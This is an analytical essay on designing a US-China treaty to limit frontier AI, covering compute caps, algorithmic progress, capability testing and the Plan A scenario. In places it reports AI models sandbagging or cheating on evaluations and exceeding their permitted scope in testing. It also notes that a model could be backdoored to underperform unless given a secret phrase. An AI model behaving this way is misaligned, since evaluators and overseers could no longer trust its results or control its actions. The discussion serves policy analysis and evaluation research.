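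Measures of what models can do also show accelerations, though at other times. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of an acceleration in three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread with a recent entry on METR's work, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic each had a single speedup of about twofold when they adopted reasoning training on a large scale, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025.

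A single sudden gain of 7.2-fold, like the one from the transformer, would use up 1.8 years of a treaty's margin at g = 3, and inspectors would have little warning. AI could make such jumps more common. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. A treaty designer might reasonably use 3 to 10 as the planning range for g, but g could fall outside that range.

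### Capability that a training cap misses

Pretraining is only part of what makes a model capable. Lorica compares GPT-4o with o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but they scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the two models differ by 0.74. Getting the same improvement just by training a larger model with the same methods would have taken about 80 times the compute. That improvement would use up most of a margin of 100.

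The MIRI draft counts reinforcement learning as training, so the FLOP limits cover it. But the limits count every operation equally. If an operation spent on reinforcement learning adds much more capability than one spent on pretraining, developers can gain capability while staying under the cap by shifting compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning. A treaty would also have to add up the compute from successive runs on the same model, or a state could improve the model through many small runs, each under the cap.

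Pachocki proposes a limit on loss instead. This would solve part of the erosion problem, because a better pretraining algorithm lowers the loss and so uses up the allowance just as more chips would. Kaplan (2026), giving Anthropic's response in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. Lorica adds Anthropic's objections that a loss limit would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

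Comparing models between states would also be difficult under a treaty. Mowshowitz notes that loss depends on the training data and on how a model divides text into pieces, so scores from different families of models aren't directly comparable. American and Chinese inspectors would need a common secret test set and access to each other's unfinished models, which would be much harder than counting chips.

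Models can also improve after all training has stopped. A reasoning model often gets a better answer by spending longer on a problem, and a training cap doesn't count the compute used for this. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) concludes that much recent progress on difficult tests was possible only with models that cost more to run. According to a Swedish news summary, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has suggested that models also differ in how well they use additional output. METR offers this as a possible reason why the trend in OpenAI's loss changed in 2026 when the trends in two broader capability measures did not.

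Run-time reasoning makes the ratio between quotas matter again, even under a common training cap. Suppose that letting a model think ten times as long improves it as much as tripling its training compute. This rate is only an illustration, and the real one surely varies by task. A state with eight times the quota could let its best model think eight times as long on an important problem, which would be equivalent to 2.7 times the training compute. At g = 3, that gives it a lead of about 11 months, less than half the lead it would get by putting its whole quota into training.

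Models trained before the treaty are a related problem. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models didn't seem able to advance superintelligence much by doing research, so they could concentrate on preventing new training. They added that once dangerous models exist, a treaty also has to control how people run them. OpenAI's base models have improved a great deal since then, so a treaty signed now would start with much stronger models already trained. It would have to rely more on limits to run-time compute, and therefore on quotas.

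### Larger margins, falling caps and limits on research

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a cap on training compute doesn't pause AI development, because training data and algorithms keep improving. Treaty designers can respond by setting the initial cap further below decisive capability, lowering the cap over time, or slowing the research that produces these improvements.

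**Larger margins.** A larger margin needs no further negotiation after the treaty begins, but the cap it requires gets much tighter as the treaty gets longer. To last ten years, the margin has to be a factor of about 59,000 at g = 3 and ten billion at g = 10. If the decisive level were 10^28 FLOP with present algorithms, a ten-year cap would be 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP at g = 3, which is restrictive but imaginable. At g = 10 it would be 10^18 FLOP, or about 17 minutes' work for one H100. A margin alone therefore suits a treaty of a few years. In a treaty based on quotas, the designers also have to measure the margin from the larger quota, because the state with that quota would reach the decisive level first.

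**Falling caps.** If the cap falls by a factor of g each year, the margin never shrinks. Scholefield and colleagues describe one proposal to review the threshold at least once a year and another to revise it as often as every couple of months. Estimating g is difficult, especially if one state has made a discovery it hasn't published. But an imperfect schedule still helps a lot. If the cap falls threefold a year while algorithms improve sixfold, effective compute only doubles each year, and a margin of 100 lasts 6.6 years instead of the 2.6 it would last under a fixed cap.

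A falling cap soon becomes hard to enforce. If the MIRI limit on training started at 10^24 FLOP and fell threefold a year, it would take 4.2 years to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring now begins. The largest cluster allowed without monitoring would also have to shrink, from 16 H100-equivalents to one after two and a half years. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if algorithms kept improving, and they think it may be impossible to monitor those.

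Quotas are even harder to reduce than training caps. If quotas fell threefold a year, each state would have to switch off two-thirds of its remaining chips every year, including chips that run AI systems in hospitals or factories. Both states would lose most of AI's economic benefits within a few years. They could instead lower the training cap alone, but then run-time compute would stay the same and become more valuable as models became more efficient.

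Someone also has to approve each cut. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, agrees to keep it. Either government could therefore block a lasting reduction. Under an automatic schedule, the cap would fall unless both governments agreed to stop it. That seems safer, because a state that had secretly found a better algorithm couldn't preserve its advantage by refusing to vote.

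**Limits on research.** Scher and colleagues would lower g directly by banning research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. They would also ban work on more efficient AI chips and on training methods designed to avoid monitoring. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. If these limits reduced g from 3 to 1.5, a margin of 100 would last 11.4 years instead of 4.2 without anyone having to switch off chips.

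Enforcement is the obvious weakness. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and check where they work. Large secret projects would probably be discovered, but a few researchers with ordinary computers might not be, especially if they were exploring something other than today's methods. AI systems running on permitted chips could also do some of the research, and it is much harder to tell what a model is working on than to detect a large training run.

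The state with the smaller quota would find research limits particularly hard to accept, because better algorithms are one of the few ways it can make up for having fewer chips. Slower progress would also increase its rival's lead if both states eventually reached the decisive level, from 1.9 years at g = 3 to 5.1 years at g = 1.5. A common training cap would remove most of that lead, so China would have good reason to insist on one before agreeing to restrict its own research.

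## Whether the decisive level can be recognised in advance

All of these margins start from an estimate of the decisive level. To make that estimate, a treaty body would have to forecast when a capability will appear, measure it once a model has it, and judge whether it would let one state coerce or outgrow the other. It could do any one of these well and still fail at the other two.

Almost everyone agrees that a reliable way to track every missile submarine would be close to decisive, but forecasts of when it might arrive range over decades, and no existing test of a language model would reveal that capability. By contrast, testers can measure a model's score in research mathematics to a tenth of a percentage point, but nobody knows what that score implies for the military balance, if anything.

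### Forecasts

METR's "time horizon" is probably the most regular trend in AI capability. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) defined a model's time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers and reported horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models in November 2026. It also found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, they would reach a working month, about 167 hours, in nine or ten months.

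In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and most likely between 15 and 40. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought this was much too low, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours. The November figure of 27 hours suggests that the original forecast was quite good, although METR had changed the tasks by then. The March measurement was a bigger problem than the forecast, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is about 13 months of progress at the November rate.

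ErnestScribbler (2026) found the same pattern when reanalysing METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human completion times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling every 3.6 months, that is a little over four months of progress. A treaty body could therefore know the speed of progress fairly well without knowing how close a model was to a ceiling.

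Equal proportional increases in time horizon also don't represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

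Scores on a single test can rise much more abruptly. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that the best model scored about 5% in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The later score comes from a revised version of the test, so the two aren't exactly comparable.

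A steady rise in ability could produce this jump. If the scores followed an S-curve like the one described earlier, they took about nine months to go from 10% to 90%. A treaty body that waited for 10% before opening negotiations would have had nine months to agree on a limit and enforce it. Once models reach the top score on a test, the test can't show how much more capable the next model is.

A bigger difficulty is that the best-measured abilities may not be the important ones. Epoch AI notes that AI capabilities have recently accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models to improve. METR's November update included tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations for METR, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports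 that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

Naam (2026) reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI sees in its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about 18 months of progress at METR's rate. Two honest inspectors could disagree by that much about the same model if one looked at benchmarks and the other at office work.

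The office evidence is only partly reassuring for a treaty. A model that does a few things extremely well, possibly including breaking into computer networks, may be enough to give a government a military advantage, even if it isn't a good all-round employee.

### The Zero Energy tests

The clearest recent case of a capability arriving faster than the testers expected comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes tests on a "cyber range", a simulated network that a model tries to break into. That April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, an AISI range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built a series of harder ranges, of which Zero Energy is the hardest so far.

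Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI took five months to design, build and secure it, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. Earlier ranges contained a deliberate weakness for models to find, but this one had none. It followed many recommended defensive practices, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI tested three OpenAI models:

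| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

The conditions helped the models. AISI switched off their cyber safeguards, no human defenders were trying to stop them, and a mistake in the set-up gave them more initial access than AISI intended. A real military network would be harder to attack. But the models worked without human help and did things AISI hadn't seen in its ranges before, such as forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools.

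If a treaty had set its capability ceiling at exactly this point, banning any model that could break into a hardened company network unaided, a treaty body relying on Zero Energy would have had no warning. AISI published its results on 1 December, nearly three months after GPT-6 Astra went on sale in early September. If AISI began work on the range after the April result, it couldn't have finished before September anyway.

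OpenAI's own assessment came only slightly earlier. It announced the model's top-level cyber rating two days before the launch, according to *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* (李, 2026), a Chinese report on the launch. The only long warning was the April result, five months before the release. To act on it, the treaty body would have had to persuade two governments that success against a weak network meant success against a strong one was close. The treaty body would have been right, but it would have been extrapolating from one model on one test.

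A better choice of test would have helped. The security company Irregular also tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and the difference between them looked much smaller. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, and that neither model solved a challenge in the top category. Testers could see from the many tasks of varying difficulty that the older model already had some of the ability. But the older model did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so human ratings of difficulty may be a poor guide to what is difficult for AI.

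Cost is also informative after models reach the maximum score on a test. Both Astra models succeeded every time on Zero Energy, but the newer one took about a third as long and cost 40% as much. A treaty body could keep tracking cost while it built a harder test.

China's nuclear command system is a far harder target than one company's network, so none of this shows that the United States could now disable it. Defenders can also use the same models to find and repair their own weaknesses. AISI measured the models' capabilities well after forecasting them badly, but its measurement does not establish whether those capabilities are strategically decisive.

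### How tests can understate ability

A model's score depends partly on the software around it. ARC-AGI-3, for example, tests whether AI can work out unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-6 Astra 62.7% with the standard software, which lets the model keep notes as it plays. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports a score of 99.9% for the same model with an adapter for the provider's own system. A foreign inspector using standard tools could therefore conclude in good faith that a model had failed a third of a test that its owner knew it could pass almost completely.

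Testers also make far fewer attempts than a state would. If a model fails 12 runs in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. To rule out a success rate of 1%, testers would need about 300 consecutive failures, which would cost roughly $130,000 at GPT-6 Astra's median price for Zero Energy. A 1% success rate can be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If attempts are independent, 100 of them give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 700 give a 99.9% chance. So the ratio between quotas could also matter close to a ceiling, because a state with seven times the quota could have a reliable capability that its rival had only some of the time, even if both used the same model.

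Some models may recognise that they are being tested and do worse on purpose. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning for signs of this. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, though the review caught the model cheating in many cases. Cheating can raise a score, so testers have to look for both. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist about how it had trained and tested the model. That seems reasonable between a company and an evaluator it works with, but the answers would be much weaker evidence if they came from a rival government.

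Governments would have stronger reasons than companies to hide results. Under a capability ceiling, a state gains by making its models look worse than they are. It could withhold its best prompts and tools, submit an older version, or train a model to do badly unless the user enters a secret phrase. It might also exaggerate what its models can do, since this may deter rivals who believe it.

Evaluators get less evidence than they would like even when a developer cooperates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave METR unusual access but removed from the published version most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Much of that evidence could also plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at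 both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Newsroom America summarises the result as a possible doubling of the pace of progress. Under a treaty, the other developers would include the rival state, so a government would be least willing to give inspectors the evidence they most need.

### What company thresholds measure

AI companies already use capability thresholds, and a treaty body would be tempted to borrow them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. In each area it defines a "High" level, at which a model makes known routes to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" level, at which it creates new ones. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 covers similar areas and adds harmful manipulation and the risk of a model undermining human control.

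These thresholds mostly concern how much a model helps a dangerous user, or what it might do on its own. Those are sensible criteria for a company, but often the wrong ones for a treaty between great powers. A model that teaches someone with basic training to make a biological weapon is extremely dangerous, but it adds almost nothing to the capabilities of the United States or China, which have thousands of trained biologists.

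The cyber thresholds are closer to what a treaty needs, but they still measure danger rather than advantage. Gooding notes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI responded by adding safeguards and selling the model to the public. A government would presumably not sell public access to a decisive weapon, so OpenAI's decision makes sense only if "Critical" means something other than "decisive".

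Gooding's article also gives a reason not to let developers set the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in an evaluation OpenAI built itself, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gooding reports, however, that independent testers found GPT-6 Astra exceeding its permitted scope.

The February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy comes closest to describing the decisive level. One of its thresholds concerns AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-class research teams in fields such as weapons, energy, robotics and AI itself, where fast progress might upset the global balance of power. The example of undersea sensing research suggests that this is the right kind of capability. But the policy doesn't specify how large a lead would upset the balance, and a company probably couldn't,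 because that depends as much on the rival's forces, factories and research as on Anthropic's models. METR also struggled to measure this capability in October, with more access than foreign inspectors are likely to get.

A single index wouldn't solve the problem either. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. In software engineering, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. A ceiling of 165 on the overall index would have banned Astra but allowed Fable 5.1, even though Fable 5.1 was better at software engineering.

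### Joint testing

American and Chinese inspectors could jointly test each state's models. A good rule would let each side test the other's models with its own prompts and tools, and would count the highest score anyone obtained. Each government would then have a reason to get the most out of its rival's model, which would deal with weak prompting and some kinds of deliberate underperformance. Joint testing wouldn't help if a state kept its best model in a building the inspectors didn't know about.

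In their work on verifiable chips, Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs that don't trust each other could each build a security processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different outputs. Tests for decisive capability could use a similar check, with two national teams running the same tests on separate equipment and investigating any large difference. The results would at least be harder for one side to fake.

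Joint testing would work better for general abilities than for military ones. To find out whether a model could locate submarines, inspectors would need sonar recordings of real submarines, and neither navy would provide them. A realistic test of an attack on command networks would require each side to reveal how its networks worked. The inspectors would have to use substitutes, which can be harder than the real thing or, as Zero Energy was in some respects, easier.

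New tests are also expensive and slow to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. Two governments could easily afford that, so time is the tighter limit. AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about 2.6-fold in that time, so testers have to design tests for models much more capable than those available when they start.

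### Research open to both sides

Plan A contains a more radical answer, called total research transparency. Everyone could see anything that one AI researcher can see, such as training code or a model's design, and could run the same experiments. The finished models would stay locked away. If one side disliked what the other was doing, the two would discuss it and perhaps ban it.

A METR researcher writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence explains why full openness would help. When METR prepared a report on risks at AI companies, it had to justify every question in advance by linking it to a specific danger, so it couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process. The replies came through lawyers and communications staff, and for months only a handful of people at METR could discuss them. Under full openness, outsiders could notice a danger nobody had thought to ask about. They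 would also see how a model improved during training, which would make it harder to hide a strong model behind a weak test result.

The United States would bear most of the losses. The blog post acknowledges that American companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and that the country would give up a large part of its lead. China would gain the most, since equal algorithms would leave compute as the main remaining difference between the two. That might make China more willing to sign an unequal quota, but the United States less willing to sign the whole package. The post predicts that the world will end up with something more limited, built on outside auditors.

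Openness about AI research wouldn't reveal how each military used its models, either. Chinese scientists could read every line of an American laboratory's training code and learn nothing about a classified project using the finished model to analyse sonar data.

### Raising the ceiling in small steps

The two governments could also start with a low cap and raise it in small steps, running tests before each increase. Nobody would then have to know in advance where the decisive level is, as long as testers could tell when it was getting close.

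Raising the cap in smaller steps reduces the jump in capability between successive models. In the earlier example, each model has 20 times the compute of the one before, and the models score 2%, 50% and 98% on a test. If the cap rose threefold at a time instead, successive models would score about 2%, 8%, 27%, 61% and 87%. If the treaty required a halt at 25%, the first model to trigger it would score about 27% with the small steps and 50% with the large ones.

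Better algorithms complicate this by raising capability between the official steps. If they improve threefold a year, capability rises by one of these steps every year even under a fixed cap, so the treaty's parties would have to lower the cap to slow the pace. At sixfold a year, each step takes about seven months, which is barely enough time to build and use one new range like Zero Energy.

Someone also has to train the more capable model before anyone can test it. If both states could train one, inspectors might discover the danger only after each already had one, and neither could be sure that the other had deleted its model. The two governments could instead allow a single training run at each new level, in a jointly guarded facility, and let national laboratories follow only if the tests went well. Others might still copy the model's capabilities. In mid-2026, AISI found that downloadable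 models trailed the best ones on cyber tasks by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025, though it warned that the gap might widen after the latest jumps in capability. Guarding the first model well would therefore delay others by months, and probably not years.

Stepwise testing works best for abilities that show up at once, such as hacking, and much less well for research. A model might pass every test on the day it is finished and then help engineers improve undersea sensors over the next three years. The cap could go up several more times before the improvement was visible. To catch this, the treaty body would have to track the pace of discovery in a few sensitive fields and wait years between steps instead of months.

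## What the ratio does when the cap is lifted or broken

Raising a cap in small steps, with years between them, works only if the treaty lasts that long. If it ends sooner, a ratio that was harmless under the cap becomes a head start. With quotas of 7 to 1, for example, the larger state can begin a training run seven times as large as the smaller state's on the day a common training cap ends. That is equivalent to a lead of about 1.8 years if algorithms improve threefold a year. A government that expects the treaty to end will judge today's quotas by the advantage they would give on that day.

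### How Plan A would work

Plan A is the most detailed attempt to deal with this problem. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes it year by year, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

In this scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029. They declare their chips, move them to data centres that the other side can audit, and jointly control the supply of new ones. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project expects the two governments to locate 98.5% of existing chips. From the early 2030s, they raise a shared capability ceiling at the same time and by the same amount. Around 2035 they pause with AI about as capable as the best human experts, and spend roughly five years using it to work out how to make stronger systems safe. If everything goes to plan, the cap never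 ends suddenly, so nobody gets a head start from having more compute.

Plan A protects the weaker state by narrowing the ratio between the two countries and making growth in compute reversible. It does not rely on a low cap. AI at the level of top experts, running in millions of copies, could well be above the decisive level.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, cites a colleague's estimate of about a 50% chance that the agreement breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years. The same author estimates a risk of about 20% that a secret project overtakes the agreement or is on course to. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that individual Plan A authors give the plan only a 3% to 15% chance of happening at all. A government that accepted the 50% estimate would have to care about the ratio after a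 collapse about as much as the ratio under the treaty.

### Two ratios in one agreement

To make the growth in compute reversible, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada. Neither could easily defend them there. If the agreement collapsed, each owner would destroy its machines rather than let the rival capture them. The chips would also need regular encrypted permission from the rival to keep running. The authors call this arrangement mutually assured compute destruction. Each country would keep a reserve of compute outside the arrangement, in proportion to what it had before the agreement.

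Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026) gives the planned shares. The last column applies the earlier head-start calculation, with algorithms improving threefold a year:

| | United States | China | Others | US-China ratio | American head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All compute in 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% | 1.75 | 6 months |
| Reserve | 80% | 8% | 12% | 10 | 25 months |

The agreement therefore contains two very different ratios, and which one applies after a collapse depends on whether the two sides disable the compute. The reserve makes Plan A easier for the United States to sign, because a collapse would restore its old advantage. But it also makes China's threat to disable the data centres less believable than America's. If the United States broke the agreement and China responded by disabling both countries' data centres, China's disadvantage would grow from 1.75:1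 to 10:1. If China broke it, the same response by the United States would improve America's relative position.

A reserve split 35 to 20 would remove this difference, but the United States would permanently give up most of its old lead.

Forethought doubts that either government would go through with the destruction. The economic losses would be certain and immediate. The two sides would have to destroy most of their physical economies, because a country with chip factories and billions of robots could soon replace its data centres. Even a few days of deliberation might be too long. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems act without human approval, but that would carry the same risk of accidental escalation as automating nuclear launches.

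If the data centres survived, the race would begin with a compute ratio of 1.75 to 1, and both countries would use the same published algorithms. Forethought worries that China could win such a race because of its industrial strength, and that this might lead to a global dictatorship. The United States therefore has most to fear from a collapse of the cap that leaves the compute intact, while China has most to fear if the compute is destroyed.

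This makes it hard to find a ratio that both would accept. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, relays one critic's view that China might agree to equality but not to a treaty that enshrined American superiority. If so, Mowshowitz thinks there may be no deal that both governments would sign, though he adds that many agreements looked impossible until they happened. Each government's willingness to sign could also depend on how far behind China is at the time. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes the plan's argument that China would sign in 2029 because it would be well behind and falling further back. In a reply to *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, one of the plan's authors accepts that if China caught up, it would have less reason to sign and the United States would have more.

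### A faster race after the pause

Plan A restrains software but lets compute grow, on the grounds that inspectors can watch chips more easily than ideas and that extra compute lets developers use safer but less efficient designs. If the agreement ends, though, that compute becomes available for a race. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a 2026 interview, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says states might then race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as they would otherwise have had.

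Forethought's figures are higher. It calculates from the plan's growth rates that total compute would rise about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. More companies and countries would also have enough compute to start one, and each might move first for fear that another would.

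These speeds are probably too high. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that some experiments take a week however many chips a laboratory has. If such waiting made up only 5% of a year-long explosion, the 2033 version would take about 32 days and the 2040 version about 19. The second hundredfold increase in compute would make much less difference than the first. But 19 days is very little time for a rival government to discover what is happening, agree on a response and carry it out.

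How much this counts against Plan A depends on what would happen without the plan. Forethought notes that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to cause human extinction, a faster one can hardly be worse. If there would otherwise be no explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10%, the extra compute could do great harm. Thomas Larsen, another of the plan's authors, accepts that building more data centres makes sense only if more capable AI brings large benefits early, verification is reliable and both sides can rely on the mutual destruction of compute.

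Forethought leans towards the opposite order. Governments would first ban new chip factories and data centres and let AI improve slowly through better software. If that proved too dangerous, they could allow more hardware later, whereas governments that started with hardware would find it very hard to destroy the data centres afterwards. The drawbacks are that software leaks to secret projects more easily and software progress may produce systems whose reasoning people can't read.

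A hardware freeze would leave much less compute for a later race, but it would also preserve a ratio of about 7 to 1, which China has good reason to reject. Plan A narrows the ratio by letting China build more. A treaty could both reduce the compute available and narrow the ratio by cutting the larger stock towards the smaller one, but the United States would then have to make nearly all the cuts.

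### Time to respond during a pause

Growing compute can undermine a pause even before anyone breaks it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower who both stop when AI can automate machine-learning engineering. At full speed, the leader's AI would surpass human scientists in every field in another 18 months. The follower is six months behind. Compute doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year.

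If the leader stopped and the follower secretly carried on, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, not six. About 81% of its initial progress comes from copying the leader, so it slows down as the gap closes and there is less left to copy. In a simplified model with constant research capacity, the follower closes about 69% of the gap in the first six months and needs another six months to close the rest.

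The leader has this catch-up time to discover the cheating and restart its own programme before the follower overtakes it. During the pause both countries accumulate chips, which shortens the catch-up time even though the capability gap between their models stays the same. A secret programme that starts a year into the pause needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7.

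Gan then asks whether both governments would pay for enough monitoring. In the main example, each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that cheats without a response gets 3.2, and its rival gets 0.6. If the rival finds out in time, it restarts and both get 1. With a probability q of timely discovery, cheating is worth 3.2(1 − q) + q, which is no better than 2.5 once q reaches 32%. To keep q at 32% while the response window shrinks, the two sides have to monitor each other more intensively:

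| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Cost of monitoring to each country | Payoff from pausing, after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

A country gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so it will not accept monitoring that imposes a burden greater than 1.5. The burden reaches that level 18.9 months into the pause, when the response window falls to 6.9 months, but Plan A's pause is supposed to last about 60 months.

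That date depends heavily on the assumptions. At half the monitoring cost, cooperation is supportable until month 31.8, and at double the cost it never begins. If compute doubles every three months, the date falls to month 10.9. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, cooperation becomes more valuable and the date rises to month 25.5.

A 32% chance of discovery also seems low for a government that fears losing its independence. It deters a rival that weighs payoffs exactly as the model assumes, but a rival that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. A 90% chance of timely discovery would take six times as much monitoring. Even at the start of the pause, that monitoring would cost about 5.2, more than three times what cooperation is worth in the example.

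Gan calls the numbers illustrative. They come from a scenario and from assumed national payoffs, for which no evidence exists, so 18.9 months is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. When Gan replaces the assumed risks with the scenario's own, in which racing brings an 80% chance of catastrophe, cooperation is supportable only between months 6.1 and 10.4. At first, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower win than restart it, so the leader's threat to restart does not deter the follower.

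The mechanism is more convincing than the dates, and it supports fixed quotas. If neither country could add compute, this mechanism would no longer shorten the window, though better algorithms still could.

### Why parity can make an agreement harder to keep

In Gan's model, equal quotas make the agreement harder to keep, though China may be more willing to sign it. A follower with as much compute as the leader doesn't need to copy the leader to catch up. It closes a six-month gap in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The agreement can't start at the cost used in the main example, but it can at half that cost, because a window of 3.4 months is then enough.

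The main example assumes an extremely unequal pair. The follower's own research is only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would make it, which is equivalent to a ratio of 58 to 1. Gan also gives a formula for followers that do no copying. Applying it to ratios closer to those between the United States and China gives:

| Leader's research compute relative to the follower's | Catch-up time at the start, in months | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
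|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | never |
| 2 | 6.0 | never |
| 4 | 8.0 | 3 |
| 7 | 9.9 | 8 |
| 10 | 11.3 | 11 |

A follower that also copied would catch up sooner. On these figures, a larger ratio makes the agreement last longer, because the leader has more time to react.

But the table mostly measures the leader's security. China would also need time to respond if the United States cheated, and Gan assumes that the follower has 12 months. In the model, the follower can also expect half of the control at stake once it restarts. That seems too generous at 7 to 1. If the leader could expect 60% of the control, the follower would gain less from cooperating and would need stronger deterrence, and the shortest workable window would rise from 6.9 months to 11.2. A follower at 7 to 1 catches up in 9.9 months, so the agreement would never start. If the leader's share were 55%, the agreement would last a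 little over two months.

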